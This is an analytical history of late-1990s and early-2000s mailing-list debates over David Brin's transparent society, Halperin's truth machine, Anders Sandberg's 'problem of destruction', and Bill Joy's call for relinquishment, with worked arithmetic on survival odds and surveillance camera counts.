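Dai did not think a transparent society was "reachable from the present". He expected surveillance in people's physical lives and anonymity online, with most activities eventually moving online. Sullivan replied that in Brin's view technology would simply bring transparency about, through small cheap cameras, quantum computers and better codebreaking. Dai then asked how Brin would prevent two things from happening:

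- Privacy becomes expensive, so that only the rich and powerful have it. They can pay for private messengers, houses in the country and offices that nobody can bug.
- Whoever controls the surveillance equipment keeps it for their own use. Dai saw no reason to expect a government to install cameras and then let everyone use them, or to expect anyone who had paid to break codes to give away the messages.

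He concluded that arguing for a transparent society made a surveillance society much more likely but did little to improve the very small chance of a transparent one.

Dai's point about control has held up fairly well for equipment that governments own. American police forces bought large numbers of body cameras after 2014, largely in the name of accountability, and in 2016 North Carolina passed a law that generally requires police to get a court order before releasing the recordings to the public. But Dai overlooked equipment that citizens buy. The man who filmed the police beating Rodney King in 1991 used his own camcorder, so he didn't need anyone to give him access.

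His claim about advocacy is harder to judge. It assumes Brin's arguments would make people more willing to accept cameras. If the cameras were coming anyway, as Brin believed, asking for access to them could do little harm.

A list member writing as Mark thought the transition would be dangerous. He wrote that Brin's ideas would need "a large number of men with guns" to enforce them and would require "a hideously oppressive intermediate state." The objection applies to a tax on encryption or a ban on remailers, but much less to open-meetings laws, which the United States had already adopted without an oppressive transition.

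A year later Paul Hughes suggested that the powerful might be watched whether or not they agreed. He expected flying cameras the size of a gnat to become widely available and to get into even the most heavily guarded government buildings. Finney replied that defenses would improve too, and that privacy might alternate between being easy and hard to protect. For example, a display that projected its image directly onto the retina would leave no screen for a gnat-sized camera to read, and an implant could later send the image through the optic nerve.

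Finney thought society could either let this contest decide how much privacy people had or try to impose an answer by agreement. He liked the idea of different communities trying different rules. But people would be tempted to break rules that went against what the technology allowed, and Finney thought physics would favor the cheats. Neither outcome of the contest guarantees that watching will be mutual. If defenses against gnats work but are expensive, only the rich can hide, as Dai feared.

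### Readers who defended Brin

Sullivan was Brin's main defender on the list. He summed up the book's attitude in a set of maxims, including that it was better to live in a country with a press corps and no constitution than in one with a constitution and no press corps. When Finney raised his fear of merged personal records, Sullivan replied that this "isn't so bad" if he knew who was collecting the information and had equivalent dossiers on them and on those in power. Dai doubted that anyone would give Sullivan that knowledge or those dossiers.

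Sullivan also thought the state would survive encryption. He imagined that tax collectors who could not find a man's money would take his car and house, or make him work for the government. Such a state would need very little information about anyone's income, so on this point surveillance matters less than either camp supposed.

Lee Daniel Crocker sided with Brin partly out of temperament. He found the cypherpunks "a bit juvenile and paranoid", and admitted the next day that this was an emotional reaction. He also argued that strong encryption was just as useful for ensuring openness as for privacy. He did not explain how, but digital signatures are the obvious example. If a camera signs each picture it records, nobody can alter the picture without invalidating the signature. In Brin's open city the police would operate some of the cameras that watched them, so citizens would need protection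 of this kind against doctored recordings.

Peter McCluskey's position was more mixed. In November 1998, after Hughes told the list that Brin wanted "equal tyranny" for everyone, McCluskey (1998) replied in *Brin* that the book clearly avoided calling for a ban on cryptography or the complete abolition of privacy. He quoted Brin's praise of the cypherpunks as some of the most brilliant and boisterous "T-cells" society had produced, a reference to the immune cells that attack infections. McCluskey approved of letting ordinary people use surveillance to break up concentrations of power, as long as the government did not force the change, but he thought Brin seemed "to waffle" on that condition.

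McCluskey's longer comments on the book were mostly critical. He suspected that novelists, who need villains, see plots where there are only broad social trends. Since the worst oppression he knew of had open support, he thought it more important to help minorities hide from hostile majorities than to uncover secret plots. But he also gave a reason why rulers might tolerate being watched. Brin had written that criticism was healthy for a nation but dangerous for a king or tyrant. McCluskey doubted that it harmed a government or the people running it. He argued that Hitler and Stalin could be killed if they failed to notice one enemy, while Nixon and Clinton, whom everyone criticized, had a better idea of who their enemies were. An elected leader might reasonably accept criticism in exchange for that knowledge, but a dictator who has already killed his rivals' friends would be foolish to.

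McCluskey also suspected that insisting on reciprocity had put some people off openness. Many programmers thought it a mistake to publish their source code because others would use it and give nothing back, yet the free operating system Linux showed how much openness could achieve without insisting on reciprocity. An institution can therefore open itself without waiting for others to do the same. It is most likely to do so when it benefits from strangers' help, as a software project does but a secret police force rarely does.

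Readers could also argue with Brin by annotating his text online. In June 1998 Greg Burch, a director of the Extropy Institute, told the list that the Foresight Institute was running an online discussion of the book. Brin had let Foresight put its first couple of chapters on the web, according to a talk published by the Bootstrap Institute. The discussion used CritLink, a program that Ka-Ping Yee had made available in July 1997. Anyone who fetched a web page through CritLink's server could attach a comment to any phrase on it, using any browser. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Archives*, McCluskey wrote a companion program for e-mail archives. CritLink worked on any web page, so readers could annotate a text without asking its author, which avoided on a small scale the problem of consent that troubled Brin's larger plan.

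### Jones on private thought, rival cultures and elites

Reilly Jones attacked the idea at length in *"Transparent" Monoculture* (Jones 1998), posted to the Extropians list in March, two months before the book appeared. Jones, a cultural conservative who had written for *Extropy*, thought Brin had revived the "Holy Watchfulness" of monasteries and Puritan villages. Sullivan answered him the same day.

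Jones argued that people need time and space to test a thought before sharing it, and that private thinking had developed in monasteries closed to the outside world and later in private libraries. Sullivan replied that a thinker needs seclusion, meaning freedom from distraction, more than secrecy. His distinction is useful for a mathematician, who loses little if someone reads an unfinished proof, but less useful for a person deciding whether to leave a church, who may need above all to keep the congregation from finding out.

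Jones accepted that mutual watching could work among people who shared a moral code, but he did not think it could work between groups with opposed codes. He regarded abortion and euthanasia as murder, and wrote that political action against them had to begin with "secret plotting", because opponents who could see the plan as it took shape would have the advantage. He also predicted that Islamic and Hindu societies would resist being made transparent to the West, and that trying to persuade them would cause a world conflict.

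Sullivan answered that the great cities were already growing alike, and that in each of them people could be anyone they wanted to be. That may address a concern about world culture, but it does not help a small movement whose opponents can attend all its meetings. Even when both sides are open, the larger side has an advantage because it can act on what it learns, while the smaller one often cannot. Sullivan had a better answer to the related worry that openness would leave America exposed to foreign enemies. He cited the physicist Edward Teller, who had argued that the free exchange of information helped American science and markets far more than it helped Soviet spies.

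The objection about elites came from a forecast in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. They expected encrypted finance to help create a class of perhaps 100 million people rich enough to live largely beyond government control, with many of the poor attached to their households as retainers. Jones found it "ludicrous" that such people would let their servants watch them in total detail. More generally, he thought Brin expected the masters of the world to "altruistically roll over".

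Sullivan denied that the plan needed any altruism. He wrote that everyone would like to be private while everyone else was open, and that transparency would come from "everyone picking at everyone else". He also doubted that a coherent set of world masters existed. Such mutual scrutiny does occur, and it explains why Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 against the president's wishes. But it works only while the powerful are rivals. They may prefer to leave one another's secrets alone, as in Brin's own story of 500 men voting one another onto corporate boards.

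Sullivan also offered what he considered a far stronger argument against transparency, that it would "work too well", as in villages and small towns. He added that even there, town leaders were a wonderful source of scandals committed behind closed doors. His example counts against Brin in two ways, because everyone watches the ordinary residents closely and the leaders still escape scrutiny.

### Near-perfect law enforcement

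In August 1998 the argument moved to a cryptography mailing list moderated by Perry Metzger, the founder of the Extropians list. Dianelos Georgoudis proposed that all money should carry the identity of its current owner and every previous one. He expected this to make theft, tax evasion and drug dealing impossible. A blackmailer could still demand diamonds, but would have trouble selling them. Under his proposal, the authorities would look at the records only after following proper procedures, and voters would control the authorities. Metzger let the message through because it was so unusual for someone on the list to say that the surveillance state was good.

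Metzger replied that anyone who could see every payment could find out who bought forbidden books or traveled to the wrong meetings. He asked how anyone could run for election against a president like Richard Nixon under such a system. He also repeated a warning from John Gilmore, another of the founding cypherpunks, that once a country has built the ideal tools for a dictatorship, it takes only a slight change in the government's attitude to produce one. The next day Metzger gave an everyday example, in which payments for a cab ride to a café and a coffee there would reveal that a man had met someone with the wrong politics. He doubted that the plan would even stop crime, since criminals would invent other ways to pay each other.

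Matt Curtin also argued that stolen credentials would become even more valuable if the records seemed infallible, because a court would almost certainly convict the person whose credentials appeared at the scene of a crime. A thief could also force the owner at gunpoint to use them. Curtin complained that Georgoudis wanted to give one authority every power except the power to abuse it, and had not explained how this could be done.

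Finney grouped the proposal with several others he had seen in the previous year or two, all of which suggested that technology could make law enforcement almost completely reliable within a liberal democracy. Brin's proposal relied on cameras, and James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine* relied on a device that always detects lies. In Halperin's future, only this device stops terrorists from misusing advanced technology, a danger that Anders Sandberg had raised with the Extropians the month before. Finney wrote that, in theory, nobody could organize a coup in such a society, because conspirators need secrecy at the start. He worried more about the majority, since laws that people routinely ignored would become "frighteningly enforceable".

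In his reasoning about coups, Finney assumes that the plotters are outside the government. Someone has to run the truth machine and decide who must be questioned with it, and a president who controls it can plan to stay in office without ever being questioned.

Metzger responded, in a message that Finney quoted, that he could not support such a society until every American could turn on a television and watch what was happening inside Fort Meade, the headquarters of the NSA. He doubted that the national security state would ever apply surveillance to itself. Once the government has given up its secrets, he wrote, "we can perhaps talk about watching the populace".

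Finney agreed that this was the danger. Well-meant arguments for transparency might lead to monitoring that was not directed at "the seats of power". He thought supporters of transparency were getting "a free ride on the issue of practicality". People were comparing idealized visions of the future, perhaps because anyone who cared about practicality thought the idea too obviously impossible to discuss. He could see the sense in choosing a goal before asking how to reach it.

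Metzger's condition reverses the usual order, in which the public accepts cameras first and asks for access later. It is a sound rule for anything that needs public consent, such as Georgoudis's money, because citizens can refuse until the government opens up. But it gives them no leverage over the cameras that shopkeepers and homeowners are already buying, which Brin thought nobody could stop.

Taken literally, Metzger's condition would also let foreign governments watch Fort Meade, so no American government was likely to meet it. He probably intended that. A weaker version, with judges or members of Congress doing the watching, would be easier for the government to accept, but the public would have to trust one part of the government to expose another.

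Steve Simmons, who mostly agreed with Brin, thought traceable money might end bribery and false accusations of fraud. He believed abuse comes when one group is allowed to hide its actions and another is not. Metzger could have agreed with that, but he expected that the government would always be the group allowed to hide.

### Equal disclosure between unequal people

All these objections depend on the powerful finding a way to avoid being watched. The security analyst Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argued that mutual disclosure would fail even if the powerful accepted it. A police officer who stops a man and sees his identification can search databases, open a record on him or put him on a secret watch list. The man can ask to see the officer's identification too, but seeing it gives him no comparable power.

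Schneier suggested treating a person's existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. As a formula, I units of information would be worth I^p to someone with power p. If the citizen has a power of 1 and the officer a power of 2, and each learns 10 units about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the officer 100. If each learns 20 units, they gain 20 and 400, so equal disclosure has widened the gap from 90 to 380. Schneier concluded that forced openness is generally good when it applies to government and bad when it applies to ordinary people.

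The formula illustrates his claim but does not support it, because the claim is built into the exponent. His best example is evidence against it. In 2005 the New York police arrested Erik Crespo, aged 17, over a shooting, and he secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defense produced the recording, the prosecution offered seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective faced an indictment for perjury. Crespo had almost no power, but the recording took eight years off the sentence he was offered because a court could punish the detective. The value of watching someone therefore depends heavily on whether anybody more powerful will act on what the watcher sees, and there may be nobody more powerful than the leaders of a government.

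Brin replied that the same formula applies to secrets, since powerful people also gain more from each thing they hide. He thought a world full of secrets would suit them better than an open one. He argued that free societies had dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another, such as unions against managers and regulators against tycoons. He said citizens could also pool their "Schneier exponent" by joining campaigning organizations. He noted that police officers kept arresting people who recorded them, but claimed that judges threw out the cases "every time".

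The powerful did not agree to be watched. In 2001 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michael Hyde, a motorist who had secretly taped the police during a traffic stop and then brought them the tape to support a complaint. The trend later moved toward Brin's position, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in another Massachusetts case that people have a constitutional right to film the police openly in public.

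*The Transparent Society revisited* (The Register, 2008) describes a panel that looked back at Brin's 1998 book at the 2008 Conference on Computers, Freedom and Privacy. Alan Davidson said the attacks of September 2001 had encouraged the government to embrace secrecy and move away from Brin's idea of reciprocity. Daniel Weitzner agreed with Brin that society needed mechanisms of accountability, but said they had not developed since 1998.

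Brin's reply about secrets also leaves out that Schneier wanted cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but no mass surveillance of the public. Brin suspected that this was Schneier's position and asked who would decide which people counted as a dangerous elite. He expected elites to control the definition and exploit every exception. Hanson had raised the same problem of drawing lines twelve years earlier. American law supports both sides. In Schneier's favor, the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires the president, members of Congress and federal judges to disclose their finances, but not ordinary citizens. In Brin's favor, Congress wrote the Freedom of Information Act to cover federal agencies but not itself.

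## Anders Sandberg and the problem of destruction, July 1998

Brin's critics mostly asked whether mutual transparency would leave people free. James Halperin, a rare-coin dealer in Dallas, however, accepted a loss of privacy because he thought weapons were becoming so destructive that people might not survive otherwise. When his argument came up on the Extropians list in the summer of 1998, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish graduate student, restated it in a more general form and called it the problem of destruction.

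### Halperin's truth machine

Halperin (1996), in *The Truth Machine*, told the story of Pete Armstrong, a programming genius who perfects an infallible lie detector in 2024. *Nothing But The Truth*, the Dallas Observer's profile of Halperin, describes the world of the book. Terrorists have biological weapons and suitcase-sized nuclear bombs, and a nuclear explosion in Belgrade has caused at least 100,000 casualties. The public is so desperate that even civil libertarians hardly object to the machine, and the government imposes the death penalty for trying to defeat it. Courts use the first models, employers and immigration officers adopt smaller ones, and eventually people wear them on their wrists. Violent crime falls steeply, and nations form a world government, partly to fight terrorism. *Truth Machine* (1996), the Publishers Weekly review, expresses doubt that anyone could reach this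 near-utopia so easily, "but it would be nice to live there".

The plot contains an objection to the idea. Armstrong secretly programs the machine to ignore his own lies, so only the man who built the system can deceive everybody else. A reader on Halperin's website raised the related problem that engineers would have to certify that the machine worked, and nobody could use it to check whether they were telling the truth.

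The Extropians took to the novel quickly. More (1996) recommended it highly in a message to the list, also titled *The Truth Machine*, and called Halperin an extropian. More's wife, Natasha More (1996), brought it into the quarrel over Brin's article that December in a message titled *Book*. Craig Presson was less satisfied with Halperin's second novel, which he had just read and which also features the truth machine. He complained in February 1998 that the machine worked as a deus ex machina that disposed of rogue artificial intelligence and "gray goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume everything around them. He would have preferred a technical defense against the goo. Yudkowsky, in a message that Stephen Adamson quoted that December, expected widespread chaos where Halperin had foreseen peace, because a truth machine would "strengthen all forms of power" and dictators could use it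 to enforce obedience just as democracies could use it to enforce honesty.

Some members wanted to build a truth machine anyway. Hara Ra's *Truth Machine Email List* (1998) announced a list on the movement's server for people interested in starting the work. Just after the attacks of September 2001, Halperin said in Reason's *A Truth Machine* (2001) that the science was moving faster than he had expected. Lawrence Farwell, who looked for signs of recognition in people's brain waves, claimed perfect accuracy and suggested screening travelers from Afghanistan for knowledge of terrorist training camps. J. Peter Rosenfeld, a psychologist doing similar studies, got about 80% accuracy.

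That gap matters a great deal when the people sought are rare. If a million people include one would-be mass murderer, a test that is right 80% of the time will wrongly flag about 200,000 of the others, and even one that is right 99% of the time will flag about 10,000. Halperin's solution therefore needs a machine that is almost infallible.

### "So what?"

In late June 1998 list members were still discussing privacy as a protection against persecution. In a message quoted on 27 June by a member writing as den Otter, Jim Barnebee advised people who feared a pogrom to encrypt everything and, as a last resort, to move to a country with strict privacy laws. Three days later Scott Badger replied to a summary of Brin's book by describing a talk he had heard Halperin give. Badger understood Halperin to say that terrorists and criminals would get ever deadlier weapons, and that before long society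 would be "practically forced" to find some way of identifying the "crazies", which would mean a loss of privacy.

Badger thought Halperin was making Brin's point, but Brin started from the claim that nobody could stop the cameras. Halperin's argument would apply even if people could stop them, because it is a reason to want some form of monitoring.

Mark, the list member who had already attacked Brin's plan as oppressive, wrote that the correct answer to this concern was "So what?" Criminals, "freedom fighters" and "free marketeers" would all have nuclear weapons, he said, and everyone else would have to deal with it. In another discussion the same day, Bryan Moss quoted John Clark's forecast that everybody on Earth would soon be able to communicate in complete privacy. If Mark and Clark were both right, people planning a massacre would have both nuclear weapons and complete privacy.

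### Sandberg's argument

Sandberg had been worrying about this for some time. In September 1996 the Australian writer Damien Broderick told the list that household nanotechnology might let "some demented or feckless brat" fill the air with nerve gas. Broderick saw no way to prevent this except strict licensing, with dangerous work confined to sealed laboratories. Sandberg answered that licensing would fail in the long run because nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, had no "easy chokepoints". He added that governments, companies and careless scientists were dangerous too, and suggested leaving Earth as soon as possible.

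In his reply to Mark on 1 July 1998, Sandberg wrote that a nuclear bomb is a local disaster, and people can improve their chances by living away from likely targets. A biological weapon can cause a global disaster, which makes distance much less useful. As technology improves, each dangerous person can do more harm, and the technology need not be a weapon. Sandberg mentioned fertilizers, genetics and computer viruses.

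He then considered the extreme case, a technology that lets someone "destroy the world from the comfort of your home". He argued that such a world is unstable because each year there is some chance that a maniac will get the technology and use it. He worried mainly about maniacs because he thought rational evil people would avoid anything that might kill them or lead an enraged humanity to hunt them down.

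The argument assumes that there is no good defense, or, as Sandberg put it, that "shields cannot compete with spears". He acknowledged that this might be false for some technologies.

### The arithmetic of survival

Sandberg gave no figures, but his reasoning can be expressed as a formula. If the chance of a final disaster is p every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to one half after ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) years, or about 0.69/p years when p is small.

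| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 500 years | Years until the odds fall to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 |

A risk that seems tolerable in any one year can therefore be very serious over a few centuries, which mattered to people who hoped to live that long.

The yearly risk, p, depends on how many people can use the weapon. If N people each have an independent chance q of using it in a given year, then p = 1 − (1 − q)^N, or roughly N × q when N × q is small. If all of the roughly six billion people alive in 1998 had access, keeping the yearly risk to 0.1% would require an average q of about one in six trillion. If only a thousand people had access, q could be as high as one in a million. Sandberg's argument is therefore strongest for technologies that nobody can restrict.

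The situation is "obviously unstable" only if the yearly chance of disaster does not shrink too fast. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year as defenses improve. The yearly risks then add up to only 0.5 over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is about 61%. If technology spreads faster than defenses, however, even a constant risk is too optimistic an assumption. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 57 years, compared with 693 years at a constant 0.1%.

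A failed attack might also change the risk suddenly, by frightening governments into acting or by giving other people the idea. Settlements beyond Earth would lower the risk of extinction. If two self-sufficient worlds each faced an independent 1% yearly risk of destruction, and the survivors of one could resettle the other within a year, the yearly chance of losing both would be 0.01%.

### Five remedies and their weaknesses

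Shields are the most attractive remedy because they require nobody to give up any freedom. Sandberg thought nanotechnological immune systems might work well against gray goo, but he knew of no protection against a nuclear fireball except living permanently in a bunker. In another message he reminded Mark that nobody had shown that there was a defense against every technology. A shield also has to be in place before the first attack, when people may not know what they are defending against.

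Sandberg called control of dangerous materials the "classic" idea. It works for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to guard, but not for computer viruses, which people can copy without any special material. Biological weapons fall in between, because a microbe can reproduce, but growing and spreading it still takes skill and equipment.

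If the materials are too common to control, society can try to track people instead. Sandberg attributed this idea to both Halperin and Brin, although Brin had not proposed cameras to prevent such attacks. He noted that governments need not hold all the power, because citizens could also watch each other. But truth machines might be impossible, the public might refuse to accept such a system, and "even a fairly dense system of observation might miss a basement lab". The last problem is especially serious for Brin's open city because it kept cameras out of homes.

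Citizens watching each other may also not understand what they see. A neighbor may recognize a burglary on a screen, but probably can't tell a vaccine culture from a weapon. Sandberg had already pointed out in February that a ruler might abuse mutual watching, citing Trevor Goodchild, the dictator in the animated series *Aeon Flux*, who has everybody watch everybody while he keeps some dirty secrets of his own.

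Surveillance would also have to serve a new purpose, preventive policing, which stops a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. Brin's accountability deters a corrupt policeman who values his job, but not someone who expects to die along with everyone else, and a successful attack may leave nobody to punish him. Prevention needs much more intrusive surveillance because the watchers have to recognize preparations that may look innocent.

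Sandberg described nanarchy as a "high-power version" of watching people, in which an autonomous system would keep everybody safe and "within certain limits". Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project, defines nanarchy as automatic government and law enforcement by nanomachines or robots, without human control. Machines small enough to be everywhere could find the basement lab, and they would have no ambitions or grudges. But if the designers set the limits wrongly, the inhabitants might be unable to change them.

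In 1998 Sandberg said only that the list and *Extropy* magazine had already discussed the problems with nanarchy. He explained his own objections in August 2001, when Brian Atkins asked what stable future there could be except "Sysop or total death". The Sysop was a proposed artificial intelligence that would control everything people could use to harm each other. Sandberg argued that no finite computer could decide in every case whether something was dangerous. The Sysop would have to forbid whatever it could not check, which would restrict human development, or allow some unknown risks. It would also need to process about as much information as the society it protected. It would have to grow as society became more complex, until civilization used most of its resources to monitor itself.

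Sandberg preferred a society that kept growing and changing, where disasters would happen but countermeasures would emerge too. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyze. This approach also requires every disaster to leave enough survivors to develop a countermeasure, which his extreme case of 1998 rules out. By 2001 he was writing that it was debatable whether any technology would be so instantly devastating. If he was right, nanarchy is unnecessary and the original argument for the problem of destruction is weaker.

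His last remedy was to make people saner, which would reduce the number of attackers. He recognized that this might not be enough, since even very rare maniacs could destroy a sufficiently advanced society. Ruling that out would require guaranteeing that everybody was nice, which, he wrote, "more or less implies some form of brainwashing".

Sandberg therefore looked for a voluntary version. Parents might choose a treatment that made their children more rational. Employers and voters would favor the treated, so more parents would choose it. He compared the result to *Gattaca*, a 1997 film about a society that favors the genetically selected, and thought it "maybe not entirely bad". But some people would refuse the treatment and might come to resent the treated as an upper class. If the dangerous people came from that group, treating 99% of the population could leave the risk almost unchanged.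 Sandberg still thought the idea worth pursuing, partly because good upbringing and education could achieve some of it without new technology.

### The replies

Sandberg said that a moderately educated attacker could already buy enough fertilizer to blow up a block or two. Mark answered that few people did, which he considered strong evidence that others greatly overstated the threat. Sandberg replied with "a simple product": population × the proportion of dangerous people using big weapons × the level of technology = the damage done. If one person in a billion attacks each year, a world of six billion has six attackers a year. They kill 600 people if each kills 100, and 60 million if each kills ten million. Mark's evidence about fertilizer concerns the proportion of attackers, while Sandberg was worried about the level of technology. The formula fails in Sandberg's extreme case, where one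 attacker can kill everyone, because additional attackers would not add to the deaths.

Mark's defense was "don't be there when it happens". On 2 July he argued that attackers would choose New York, Tokyo or Washington, and that the odds of anyone dropping a nuclear or biological weapon on his village were almost zero. This did not answer Sandberg's distinction between local and global disasters, because an infectious disease released in Tokyo might still reach the village. Mark also expected to leave Earth eventually. Sandberg, who had recommended the same thing in 1996, now wanted him to show that individuals could get into space before the danger became severe.

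Mark had a stronger argument against prevention. He wrote that nobody could stop the crazies "without putting electrodes in everyone's brains", and that he would do everything he could to destroy anyone who tried. He expected any serious attempt to be so oppressive that "freedom fighters" would attack it with nuclear weapons. A monitoring system could therefore create some of the attackers it was meant to stop. Monitoring might still work, but its supporters would have to account for the people it provoked.

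Michael Lorrey made a similar point about governments. He argued that when rebels stage small attacks and the government cracks down, the crackdown wins sympathy for the rebels. He thought the present danger was almost nonexistent and cited the sarin attack in Japan as the only nuclear, biological or chemical attack by crazies. He overlooked at least one other, in 1984, when followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. Still, Sandberg agreed that the danger was small for now. Lorrey also joked that if a madman could get a nuclear bomb, he himself could build a nuclear rocket and leave. Getting a bomb would be easier than building a rocket, since the madman might steal the bomb.

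Other members were more sympathetic to escape. Den Otter recommended remote islands and then space, because distance "buys you time". He thought it only logical that someone would eventually use the new technologies to cause harm, and that if humanity went extinct, it would probably happen in the coming decades. He therefore accepted most of Sandberg's forecast but wanted no monitoring. His advice that "all our eggs should not be in one basket" is sound if the separate settlements can survive on their own, but few people in 1998 had any prospect of reaching one.

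Badger found Mark's attitude disturbing and wrote that transhumanism should be about "US transcending OUR limits". Sandberg agreed, but said people did not need to care about others to see the advantage of cooperating. He thought society was managing the problem "rather well" by finding and punishing offenders, whether this was done by a king, the police or a private legal system. Cooperation might stop being the best strategy if extremely powerful and untraceable attacks became possible, but he thought that time had not come. He wanted list members to estimate when each technology would become dangerous, find possible solutions and their limits, and work out which solutions people could put into practice.

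Bryan Moss asked who the "crazies" were. He knew of no mental illness that made people want to destroy the world, and expected most attackers to have "very real reasons". Sandberg largely agreed. People who combined a persecution complex with megalomania usually sent mail bombs, he wrote, and few terrorist groups had much technical skill. The main exception was the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which he thought would make a perfect case study. (Bostrom later called people willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".)

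Sandberg added that terrorists might want a weapon of mass destruction as insurance, so they could threaten to take everyone with them if attacked. This makes his earlier distinction between maniacs and rational evil people less useful, because a group could acquire such a weapon for rational reasons and then use it out of panic or after a change of leader. Making people saner would do little to prevent this, but controlling materials might still help.

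Nobody on the list produced the risk estimates Sandberg had asked for. On 3 July Hara Ra disputed Barnebee's claim that a clever fifteen-year-old with an old Commodore computer could do more damage than an atomic bomb, pointing out that outsiders could not reach most of the important military systems. Much of the remaining discussion was about survivalism and the software failures that some members expected in 2000.

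Sandberg's phrase appeared on the list again on 13 September 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when J. R. Molloy replied to him under the subject line "Problem of destruction". Sandberg later became a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The institute's list of 2018 publications includes Sandberg's technical report on how quickly a civilization could settle the universe. It also includes *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, which he wrote with Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and others, about biological knowledge that could be dangerous if it spread.

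## Universal surveillance as a condition of survival: arguments from 2000 to 2006

In 1998 Anders Sandberg listed universal surveillance as one of several remedies, though he had doubts about it. In the spring of 2000 the Extropians discussed the stronger claim that no technological civilization could survive for long without it.

The claim came up during a quarrel about fascism. A list member writing as Zero Powers guessed that Michael Lorrey considered him a fascist because he supported gun control and transparency. Zero Powers had nearly finished Brin's book and, like Brin, wanted transparency to be mutual. Another member, KPJ, told him that rulers would keep the equipment for themselves, much as Wei Dai had argued in 1997. Lorrey complained that Zero Powers was the list's keenest advocate of openness but would not reveal his own name or location.

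### Insurers as watchers

On 29 March Phil Osborn described a conversation from about 1979 with Conrad Schneiker, whom he had met at monthly parties at a libertarian business. As Osborn understood him, Schneiker believed that only a civilization with universal surveillance could survive advanced technology, because the price of wiping out the species was falling exponentially. He thought a central Big Brother could not manage the danger for long, because nobody would oversee it, but a competitive system might, probably one in which insurance companies looked for people taking forbidden risks.

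This is a second-hand summary of a conversation about twenty years old, so it is weak evidence of what Schneiker said. If Osborn remembered it correctly, the argument predates Sandberg's messages by almost two decades.

The faster the price falls, the more urgent the argument is. Suppose killing everyone would cost $1 trillion now. If the price halves every ten years, it will reach $1 million in about 200 years. If it halves every two years, that will take about 40. Osborn gave no rate, and defenses may get cheaper too.

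Insurers have some advantages as watchers. They have a good reason to inspect their clients' laboratories because they must pay for accidents, and clients can leave an insurer that abuses what it learns. But an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $10 billion and a client has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million, whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or kill everyone. It therefore has no financial reason to take more care to prevent extinction than to prevent a $10 billion disaster.

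In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) cited a paper by David Forrest that found a similar flaw in relying on legal liability. No developer of nanotechnology could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop it. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

Competition among insurers could also weaken the monitoring. People with something to hide would choose the insurer that inspected least, and the most dangerous people would buy no insurance unless somebody forced them to. Whoever forced them would need much of the central power that Schneiker wanted to avoid.

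### Joy and verification

In an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves and because people could use the technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He called the resulting danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

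Joy also thought that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because someone could design a nanotechnological weapon to affect only one region or people with certain genes. If he was right, a monitoring system would have to detect many more people than the maniacs Sandberg had worried about.

Joy rejected defensive shields, such as the kind of immune system for the biosphere that the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed, because he feared that it might attack the biosphere itself. He also doubted that people could escape into space without taking their problems along. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, in which humanity would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

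Someone would then have to check for cheating. Joy wrote that this gets harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been a fairly easy case, because civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and instruments could detect tests and radioactivity. The new technologies had no such division, and companies worldwide were developing them for profit. Joy therefore wanted verification similar to that for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He hoped that new protections for intellectual property would make inspection acceptable, and that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it.

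Joy did not propose watching everyone. But if knowledge alone is enough to make a weapon, inspectors who visit only companies and laboratories will miss a person working at home. His premises therefore lead to much wider monitoring than he asked for, unless the work still needs traceable equipment.

Joy's best example of relinquishment, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, was less encouraging than he suggested. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Joy had predicted this conflict, and it arose over a treaty far narrower than the one he wanted.

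### How many cameras?

While Joy's readers were considering inspections, Lorrey tried to show that universal surveillance was physically absurd. He assumed that a camera with a 90-degree field of view gives a useful picture up to 50 meters away and therefore covers about 7,500 square meters. He divided the world's land area by this figure and got 20 trillion cameras.

His answer was a thousand times too large. The land area he used, 148.3 million square kilometers, is 1.483 × 10^14 square meters, but he wrote a number 100 times greater. He then made a division error that added another factor of ten. At 7,500 square meters per camera, the correct answer is about 20 billion cameras.

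Lorrey also made a mistake in the other direction by using about the area of a full circle for a camera with a 90-degree view. A circle with a radius of 50 meters has an area of 7,854 square meters, close to his figure of 7,500. A 90-degree view covers a quarter of that circle, or 1,963 square meters, which raises the total to about 76 billion.

| | Lorrey's estimate | Arithmetic corrected | Arithmetic and angle corrected |
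|---|---|---|---|
| Land area in square meters | 1.483 × 10^16 | 1.483 × 10^14 | 1.483 × 10^14 |
| Square meters per camera | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1,963 |
| Cameras | 20 trillion | 20 billion | 76 billion |
| Cameras per person, for six billion people | 3,300 | 3.3 | 13 |
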